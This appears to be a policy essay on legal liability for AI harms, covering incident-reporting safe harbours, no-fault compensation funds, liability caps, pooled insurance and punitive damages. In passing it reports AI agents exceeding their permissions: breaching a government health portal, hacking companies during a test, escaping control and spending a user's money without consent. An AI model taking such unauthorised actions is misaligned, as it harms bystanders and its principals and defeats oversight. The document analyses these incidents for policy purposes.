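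Trahan, who had co-written the preemption draft in June, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue a developer when its agents cause harm. These include companies such as Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI over the test and no chance to refuse the risk. The two drafts are compatible because a single federal rulebook can coexist with stronger rights to sue.

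The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers of the largest models strictly liable for catastrophes. Its threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The Illinois bill uses almost the same threshold but removes liability above it.

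The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence. Its bill would let victims bring class actions, forbid compulsory arbitration and liability waivers, and allow lawsuits for six years after an injury is discovered. A company that released a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would remain strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes. Businesses and individuals who only used the model would be exempt.

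The second bill, described in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), would apply existing product liability law to these models and treat the developer as the manufacturer. It lists factors for courts to examine when deciding whether a model is defective, including human control mechanisms, security and testing before release. Under either bill, a developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own.

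Strict liability would restore the incentive that the Illinois bill removes, but only up to what a developer can pay. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for a $10 billion accident, but a smaller one might not have the assets to. The institute itself warns of failures too large for any insurer to cover.

### Protection for reporting an incident

The federal government has meanwhile moved towards a much narrower protection for companies that report incidents. This began in October 2026, when the new Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, told developers to disclose incidents immediately. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

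At a closed meeting on 12 November, the task force's officials took a softer line, advising agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months to encourage companies to report serious incidents. An unnamed official said that the old standards for regulatory action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026).

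A presidential memorandum on cyber threats followed in early December. It gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports and ease liability for those who make them, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing* (Stan, 2026). It applies to people and companies that report a weakness or an incident to repair or prevent damage, even where the law does not require disclosure. Companies remain responsible for cleaning up and preventing a recurrence, 정 (2026) reports for the South Korean site iNews24.

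An agency can decide not to fine a company or bring a case against it, but this doesn't give the company immunity from private suits, because the agency cannot cancel an injured person's claim under state law. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and the developer reports it the same day. Regulators might impose no penalty, but the hospital and its patients could still sue for their losses. They might also use the report as evidence unless another law kept it confidential, and that risk could make the developer's lawyers reluctant to send it.

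Such protection can be narrow, as it is in aviation. An American pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days to a system run by NASA. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and passengers can still sue the airline.

The reporting of AI incidents needs to improve. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. According to Fischer and Presta, state reporting rules define a critical incident so narrowly that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met the definition.

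Some companies report incidents without any promise of protection. Anthropic told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website, as Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. But a company is more likely to volunteer an embarrassing mistake than one that could lead to a large fine.

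### Certainty for companies and losses for victims

A safe harbour could make companies safer as well as more open. Under negligence law, a developer learns what due care required only when a court decides, perhaps years after the accident. With a safe harbour based on a published standard, it would know the requirements in advance, and the standard could be stricter than normal industry practice.

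In the earlier model, a strictly liable company with $2 billion in assets refuses the $30 million precaution because it would cut the company's expected damages by only $20 million a year. If a certificate required the precaution and removed all liability, the company would take the precaution, because spending $30 million would then avoid all $40 million of its expected yearly damages.

This argument depends on someone knowing which precautions to require, and for some of the gravest dangers nobody does yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a proposed framework for regulating advanced AI. It points out that experts have no agreed way to test for loss of control, for AI that improves itself, or even for the ability to help with biological weapons. The framework would leave a federal body to develop the tests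 later with the companies being tested. Its liability provisions depend on the term "severe risk", which it does not define.

Vague standards also reduce the promised certainty, since companies and victims would go to court over whether the developer had met them. Even a clear standard gives developers little reason to take precautions it doesn't include.

The argument that lawsuits will drive useful products off the market is also weaker for AI than it was for vaccines or nuclear power. AI developers are still raising money and releasing new models as lawsuits against them accumulate.

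Even a well-designed safe harbour would not prevent every accident, and the proposals so far provide nothing for the victims. In the example, the certified company still has a 1% chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm. Without the certificate, victims could at least have recovered the company's $2 billion. Under the Illinois bill, a family bereaved in a disaster would have no claim against a developer that was merely careless. Unlike the family of a worker killed on the job, it would also have no compensation scheme. The family could recover something only if someone else, such as the business that used the model, was also at fault and could pay.

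## Whether an AI fund could be exchanged for immunity, and on what terms

Giving money away does not by itself protect a company from lawsuits, however much it gives. If Anthropic's fund paid someone injured by a Claude model, that person could still sue, though a judge might subtract the payment from the damages. To gain protection, an AI developer needs either a statute that limits claims against it or releases, in which people with claims agree to give them up.

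### What a statute or a release could cover

A statute can limit the claims of people who have not been hurt yet and have never heard of the bargain, but its reach depends on which legislature passes it. Illinois can change its own law, but someone injured in Ohio would usually sue under Ohio's. Congress could override every state's law, but not a foreign country's. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely linked the mayor to a bribery scandal. An American liability shield would not stop an Australian court from hearing such a case.

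A release offers narrower protection because it covers only the claims of those who grant it. If the federal government accepted 5% of OpenAI's shares, it could promise not to bring federal cases over the company's past conduct, but it could not give up the claims of Florida or of a bereaved family. The Sacklers faced this limit in the Purdue case.

People can release claims over harm they have already suffered, as those who took final payments from BP's fund did. Releases of future claims are harder to get. An AI developer can put a waiver in its terms of use, but courts often refuse to enforce one after a serious injury, and bystanders never agree to the terms. A public fund could ask everyone to sign a release in return for a yearly dividend. But OpenAI's reported stake would pay about $6 a person, and few people would give up the right to sue over a future injury for that.

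### Three kinds of harm

AI can hurt people in very different ways, and the past bargains fit some of them much better than others.

| Harm | Example | Closest past bargain | Is there a claim to give up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent injuries and losses | A chatbot gives dangerous advice, or an AI agent spends money without permission | Workers' compensation and vaccines | Yes, though it is often hard to prove |
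| Rare catastrophes | Someone uses AI to make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid | Nuclear power | Yes, possibly for more than a developer could pay |
| Lost work | A publisher replaces its translators with AI | None | Usually not |

Tran sorts AI harms by how complicated they are and how long they take to unfold. Private insurers are best suited to simple losses with identifiable victims, while compensating victims of disasters on the scale of a nuclear accident usually takes some government money as well.

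### Why lost work gives no right to sue

A worker who loses a job to AI suffers a loss, but usually nobody has broken a legal duty by causing it. Courts have long treated losses from competition the same way. In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a newcomer whose school had forced them to cut their fees, and the court held that they had no claim. American employers can generally dismiss people because a machine does the job more cheaply, unless a contract or a discrimination law prevents it, though large employers must give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs.

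The AI developer is further removed from the worker than the employer is, since it only sold the employer a product. Product liability law requires a defect, and an AI system that replaces a translator has usually worked as intended. Some displaced workers can sue on other grounds. An illustrator might have a copyright claim if a developer copied their pictures to train a model, but that claim is for the copying, and it would exist even if the illustrator still had plenty of work.

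Workers displaced by AI have no legal claim to give up in exchange for a compensation fund. A developer could still ask Congress for protection from injury suits in return for paying into one, but the people who lost the right to sue would not be the people who received the money. A displaced translator would get a payment, while a patient harmed by a careless AI diagnosis would lose the right to sue and get nothing. Under workers' compensation, the injured workers who lost the right to sue were also the ones who received payments, which is largely why the Supreme Court upheld it in 1917.

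Congress has helped displaced workers before without any such exchange. In 1962 it created Trade Adjustment Assistance for people who lost their jobs to imports. The government paid, and importers received no immunity because nobody could have sued them.

A levy on AI companies could pay for similar help. The main objection to a flat levy is that it gives a company no reason to be careful. This matters much less for job losses, because they are not accidents that more care would prevent. A levy on each use of AI would slow the replacement of workers a little, but it would also raise prices for customers.

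### No-fault payments for everyday harm

Frequent injuries and losses are the best candidates for a fund. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, collects several small cases. In one, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on a dozen eggs without permission, despite safeguards OpenAI had built to prevent this.

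A $31 loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Even a much larger claim might fail, because the reporter had logged the agent into a grocery account that held his payment details. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a person who is even 1% at fault can recover nothing for negligence. Most other states reduce the award, and many deny it entirely once the victim is about half to blame. Injured workers faced the same defence before 1911. People with weak claims like these would lose little by giving up the right to sue in exchange for a fund, and could gain a good deal.

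Under a no-fault scheme, a claimant would need to show only that an AI agent caused the harm and that the harm was of a kind the fund covered. Haykel lists several obstacles:

- Nobody has enough data on losses to set contributions or a scale of payments.
- AI agents do so many kinds of work that one scale would be hard to write.
- If membership is voluntary, the safest developers may stay out so as not to subsidise the others.
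- Developers may spend less on safety once the fund pays for their mistakes.

A pilot scheme could start with a narrow category of harm, such as unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount made by AI financial agents. The government could also require companies to report incidents, which would supply some of the missing data.

The report's most relevant suggestion is to give developers immunity only if they undergo outside audits and join a no-fault scheme. None of the bills now before legislatures includes the second condition, though a no-fault scheme would at least pay the people who lose the right to sue.

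The safety preserved by such a hybrid would depend on which claims were left outside it. Haykel describes three ways to limit a liability shield: confine it to one setting, such as professional use; cap the damages; or bar claims only by customers who have a contract with the developer. The last keeps the developer answerable to bystanders, who never chose the product. It works better for a hospital that can negotiate its contract than for a teenager who clicks "accept". A threshold like the one in no-fault motor insurance would help, with the fund handling unauthorised purchases and the courts still hearing cases about deaths and serious injuries.

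*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cap on liability as a reward for adopting certified safety practices. It cites the nuclear cap as a model for encouraging voluntary adoption. But safety rules were compulsory for reactor owners, who could not operate without a licence. The nuclear case is therefore better evidence for combining a cap with compulsory regulation.

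### A cap with compulsory insurance

The most developed proposal for catastrophes is Trout's adaptation of the nuclear system. It would apply only to "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define these by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). For these events, the developer's liability would have three features:

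- It would be strict. The developer could not argue that it had been careful, though it could still object that a claimant had caused the loss or failed to limit it.
- It would be exclusive. Victims could claim only from the developer, so the cloud provider and the business using the model would be immune.
- It would be limited, and the developer would have to carry insurance.

Under such an exchange, victims would not have to prove fault or work out which company was to blame, and developers would know the most they could owe.

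Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. This is a guess about how companies behave, and no estimate supports it. Doing less could also be the right response to a danger that nobody knows how to reduce. And some disasters would far exceed the cap. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, but COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, 80 times $200 billion.

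Exclusive liability is riskier for AI than for reactors. A utility both runs the reactor and pays for the accident, but an AI developer may not know that a customer has connected its model to a water system with no human supervision. Under this plan, that customer would owe the victims nothing. The counterargument is that users can do less to prevent accidents as models become more autonomous, so the developer can usually prevent them more cheaply. Where it can't, the law could let the developer recover money from a reckless customer.

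Insurance could cover only a fraction of $200 billion. In a 2025 article, Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of coverage. Insurers told Trout that they might cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.5% of the limit or less. Insurers would probably refuse to cover AI catastrophes for much more than $500 million.

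The article therefore recommends that the law require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of catastrophe insurance, and forbid insurers to exclude attacks on infrastructure or weapons of mass destruction. A developer could not satisfy the rule through a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because nobody outside the company would then be checking its work. The government would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they failed to agree, the government would make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly at a higher price.

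Trout expects a mutual insurer to do more for safety than an ordinary one, because its members profit from preventing one another's accidents and have the expertise to judge them. A broad requirement to carry a small policy would do much less, because insurers would spread their attention over thousands of customers and wait to learn the risk from claims.

Trout now works for a company that sells AI insurance and so has a commercial interest in compulsory cover, though the 2024 proposal predates that job. The later article weakens the original case by finding that inability to pay damages is not the main problem for the largest developers, several of which could pay $20 billion themselves. It puts more weight on competition for customers, overconfident founders, and safety research that helps competitors as much as the company that funds it.

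### What five developers would owe

Insurers might provide $20 billion, so someone else would have to pay for damages between that amount and a $200 billion cap. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a company causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of it, the other leading developers should cover the rest. States already require insurance companies to do this when one of them fails.

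Friedman's plan adds to what developers owe rather than shielding them from liability, and it takes effect only if courts first hold somebody liable. Developers might still accept it in return for a cap on their liability, as reactor owners in effect did. However, the nuclear pool has 95 reactors, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. The table assumes five developers with equal shares.

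| | Nuclear pool | Five developers, same total | Five developers, larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total from the pool | $15 billion | $15 billion | $200 billion |
| Owed by each member | $158 million | $3 billion | $40 billion |
| Share of the money lost if one member cannot pay | About 1% | 20% | 20% |

Large technology companies could pay $3 billion. The $40 billion is close to the value of the stake OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving away, but shares are much easier to hand over than cash. Nuclear plant owners pay their premiums over a little more than six years. If each developer paid the $40 billion on the same schedule, it would owe about $6 billion a year.

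In mid-2025 Trout judged that a sudden $20 billion bill would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon but could bankrupt several AI start-ups, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on investors' willingness to put in more money. Both companies are much larger now, but they might still have to raise cash just after an AI disaster, when investors would be least willing to provide it.

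The company that caused the disaster is also one of the fund's five members. If it couldn't pay anything, the other four would owe $50 billion each for a $200 billion loss. If one of those then failed, the remaining three would owe about $67 billion each. A ceiling on each member's share, like the nuclear industry's, would stop the failures from spreading but leave victims or taxpayers with the rest of the loss.

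A big advantage of a small pool is that its members have good reason to watch each other. The precaution in the earlier model costs $30 million a year and saves $100 million in expected damages. If 95 companies shared all losses equally, each would save about $1 million, and 29 of them would have to join together before the precaution paid for itself. In a pool of five, each would save $20 million. The developer still wouldn't buy the precaution alone, but it would if just one rival contributed at least $10 million.

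Friedman would strengthen the developer's incentive by requiring others to pay only after the developer's money ran out. A developer with $10 billion or more would then bear the whole loss in this example and buy the precaution itself. A developer with $2 billion would save only $20 million by buying it, while its four rivals would save the other $80 million.

There may be reasons not to let a leading developer go bankrupt, since a less careful company could buy its models and hire its staff. Friedman therefore considers letting the other developers pay sooner and treating the money as a loan.

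Each company's share would depend on its "riskiness", estimated from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its AI revenue. These mostly measure a developer's size, so two companies of the same size would owe the same amount even if one tested its models far more thoroughly. The formula would therefore discourage companies from developing and selling AI more than it would discourage carelessness.

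Mutual dependence can also encourage companies to hide problems. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and embarrassing evidence about both began to come out. According to Trout, other reactor owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did. Five AI developers could agree to keep quiet more easily than dozens of utilities. Because they are also competitors, they would need an exemption from antitrust law to set safety rules together. They might use that exemption to keep newcomers out. A pool would be safer with a regulator that could see what the members learned about each other.

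### The government as last insurer

Some disasters would cost more than any pool of companies could cover. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) argues that the government already carries this risk, because it could not refuse to help victims or rescue a vital industry, so it might as well charge for doing so. Under this proposal, developers of the largest models would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover losses beyond what they could insure.

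Trout wants to base this fee on risk, unlike the old federal fee for reactors, which was based on their size. Officials would estimate how much harm various disasters would cause, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the likelihood of each in a yearly survey.

Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, so the survey would ignore a company's answers when setting that company's own fee, and most respondents would be independent. The survey would also pay people for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. For example, if the experts expect 15% of the group to put a risk at one in 1,000 and 30% do, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. In theory, people then do best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to be honest too.

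The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with many backers. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If five developers each give $1 million, the government adds $20 million, for a total of $25 million. If one developer gives $5 million alone, the government adds nothing.

Honest experts can still be wrong, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to check them against. Trout also recommends basing the fee on computing power. Unless the fee also varied with a developer's safeguards, it would have the same defect as the old reactor fee. The government could not pay for the worst outcomes either, so for those the fee would act as a tax on dangerous work rather than as insurance.

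Tran questions whether it would be fair for taxpayers to cover a private AI company's risks. Governments backed vaccines and nuclear power partly because the public needed disease control and electricity, and the case for backing an AI company is less clear.

### Weil's case for full liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil would keep developers fully liable and make them pay extra for smaller accidents that might easily have become disasters, because no court can collect damages for a disaster that bankrupts the company or kills the people who would sue.

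Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and does $10 million of damage, and a court finds that it had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion. The expected value of the harm that didn't happen is $1 billion, so under Weil's approach the developer would owe roughly that much in punitive damages on top of the $10 million. A large developer could pay this, so it would have a reason to prevent disasters too large for it to pay for.

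Trout makes four objections to punishing a company for harm that did not happen. Such punishment would be new and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Accidents that give useful warning might be rare. Juries would give very different estimates of what could have happened. Such a vague threat might also lead developers to hire better lawyers before hiring more safety researchers.

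Punitive damages in this example are 100 times the compensation, which raises a serious constitutional problem. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of punitive damages above nine times the compensation would be acceptable. Congress might avoid this problem by creating a fine for near misses, like the Clean Water Act's fine for each barrel of oil spilled.

The objection about estimates applies to Trout's plan too, because it also depends on someone guessing the odds of an unprecedented event. A court would at least have a real accident to examine and could order the developer to hand over its records. Experts answering a survey would have less evidence, but they could give their estimates before anything went wrong.

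Exchanging a fund for immunity could also keep near misses hidden. Weil's plan relies on ordinary lawsuits over modest accidents to bring them to light. If a no-fault fund quietly settled all claims from such accidents, no court would ask how much worse the accidents could have been. A fund could avoid this by publishing its claims and referring suspicious ones to a regulator with the power to fine.

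### Whether premiums could follow safety

All of these plans except Weil's need some way to charge a careful developer less. For everyday losses, experience rating should work well. Suppose a company's agents make 100 million purchases a year and get one in 10,000 wrong, producing about 192 claims a week. If the company halved its error rate, claims would fall to about 96 a week, and an insurer could notice within weeks.

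Catastrophes can be harder to insure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) condenses the eight usual tests of whether insurers can cover a risk into six. These include whether losses happen at random, whether the largest one has a limit and whether customers can afford the premium. Unauthorised purchases pass easily, but a biological attack fails at least the first test, because someone intends it, and may fail the others.

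Even a good claims record for AI agents goes out of date quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task an AI agent can finish alone doubles about every four months. Insurers base workers' compensation premiums on three years of past claims. In three years, task length would double nine times, to about 500 times the original, so the oldest claims would involve a very different product.

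The insurer that employs Trout led their report, which also had contributors from universities, other insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The report proposes that insurers set premiums using safety tests instead of past claims. An insurer would attack an AI system to see whether the system could be made to misbehave, and base the premium on the result. The nuclear industry's liability insurer already does something similar when it adjusts each plant's premium after an inspection.

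Insurers can also refuse cover to a company that lacks a basic safeguard, as cyber insurers do when a customer's staff log in with only a password. Some evidence suggests that monitoring works, at least for drivers. A study that Trout cites found that drivers who let an insurer track them in the hope of a discount became 30% safer.

For the gravest dangers, though, experts have not agreed on what to test. Insurers have done reasonably well with rare risks they had anticipated, such as reactor accidents, and badly with those they had not, such as the September 11 attacks. Where they cannot measure how careful a company is, they will charge by its size and line of business, which affect how much AI it uses but not how safely. They may also find it cheaper to reduce lawsuits than accidents. Research on cyber insurance has found insurers hiring lawyers who help companies keep damaging findings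 hidden.

Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so a fault in one model could produce claims against thousands of businesses on the same day. Nobody could have predicted those claims from the businesses' own safety records. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at the model's supplier, at least for now. That would protect the insurers but leave the businesses and their victims with the largest shared risk.

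Open weights make a fund even harder to run. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove the safeguards from their copy and use it without the developer having any record. No insurer can monitor those copies, and a levy on sales collects nothing from a free download. A fund could charge the developer once, at release, for the harm expected over several years. But if the developer were abroad and refused to pay, the fund would have to turn victims away or charge its members for harm caused by a competitor's model. Signatories to the tobacco settlement had a similar worry about companies outside it.

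A no-fault fund also has to decide whether AI caused the harm. For an unauthorised purchase, the agent's log may show whether the agent made it. The fund could presume causation in such cases, as the vaccine programme does for injuries listed in its injury table. When someone dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, even a complete transcript can't show for certain whether the chatbot caused the death, because the person may have been ill long before. Paying every such claim would charge developers for deaths they did not cause, but a fund that required strict proof would reject most families, as the emergency vaccine programme rejects most claimants. Until researchers understand these cases better, a fund should leave them to the courts.
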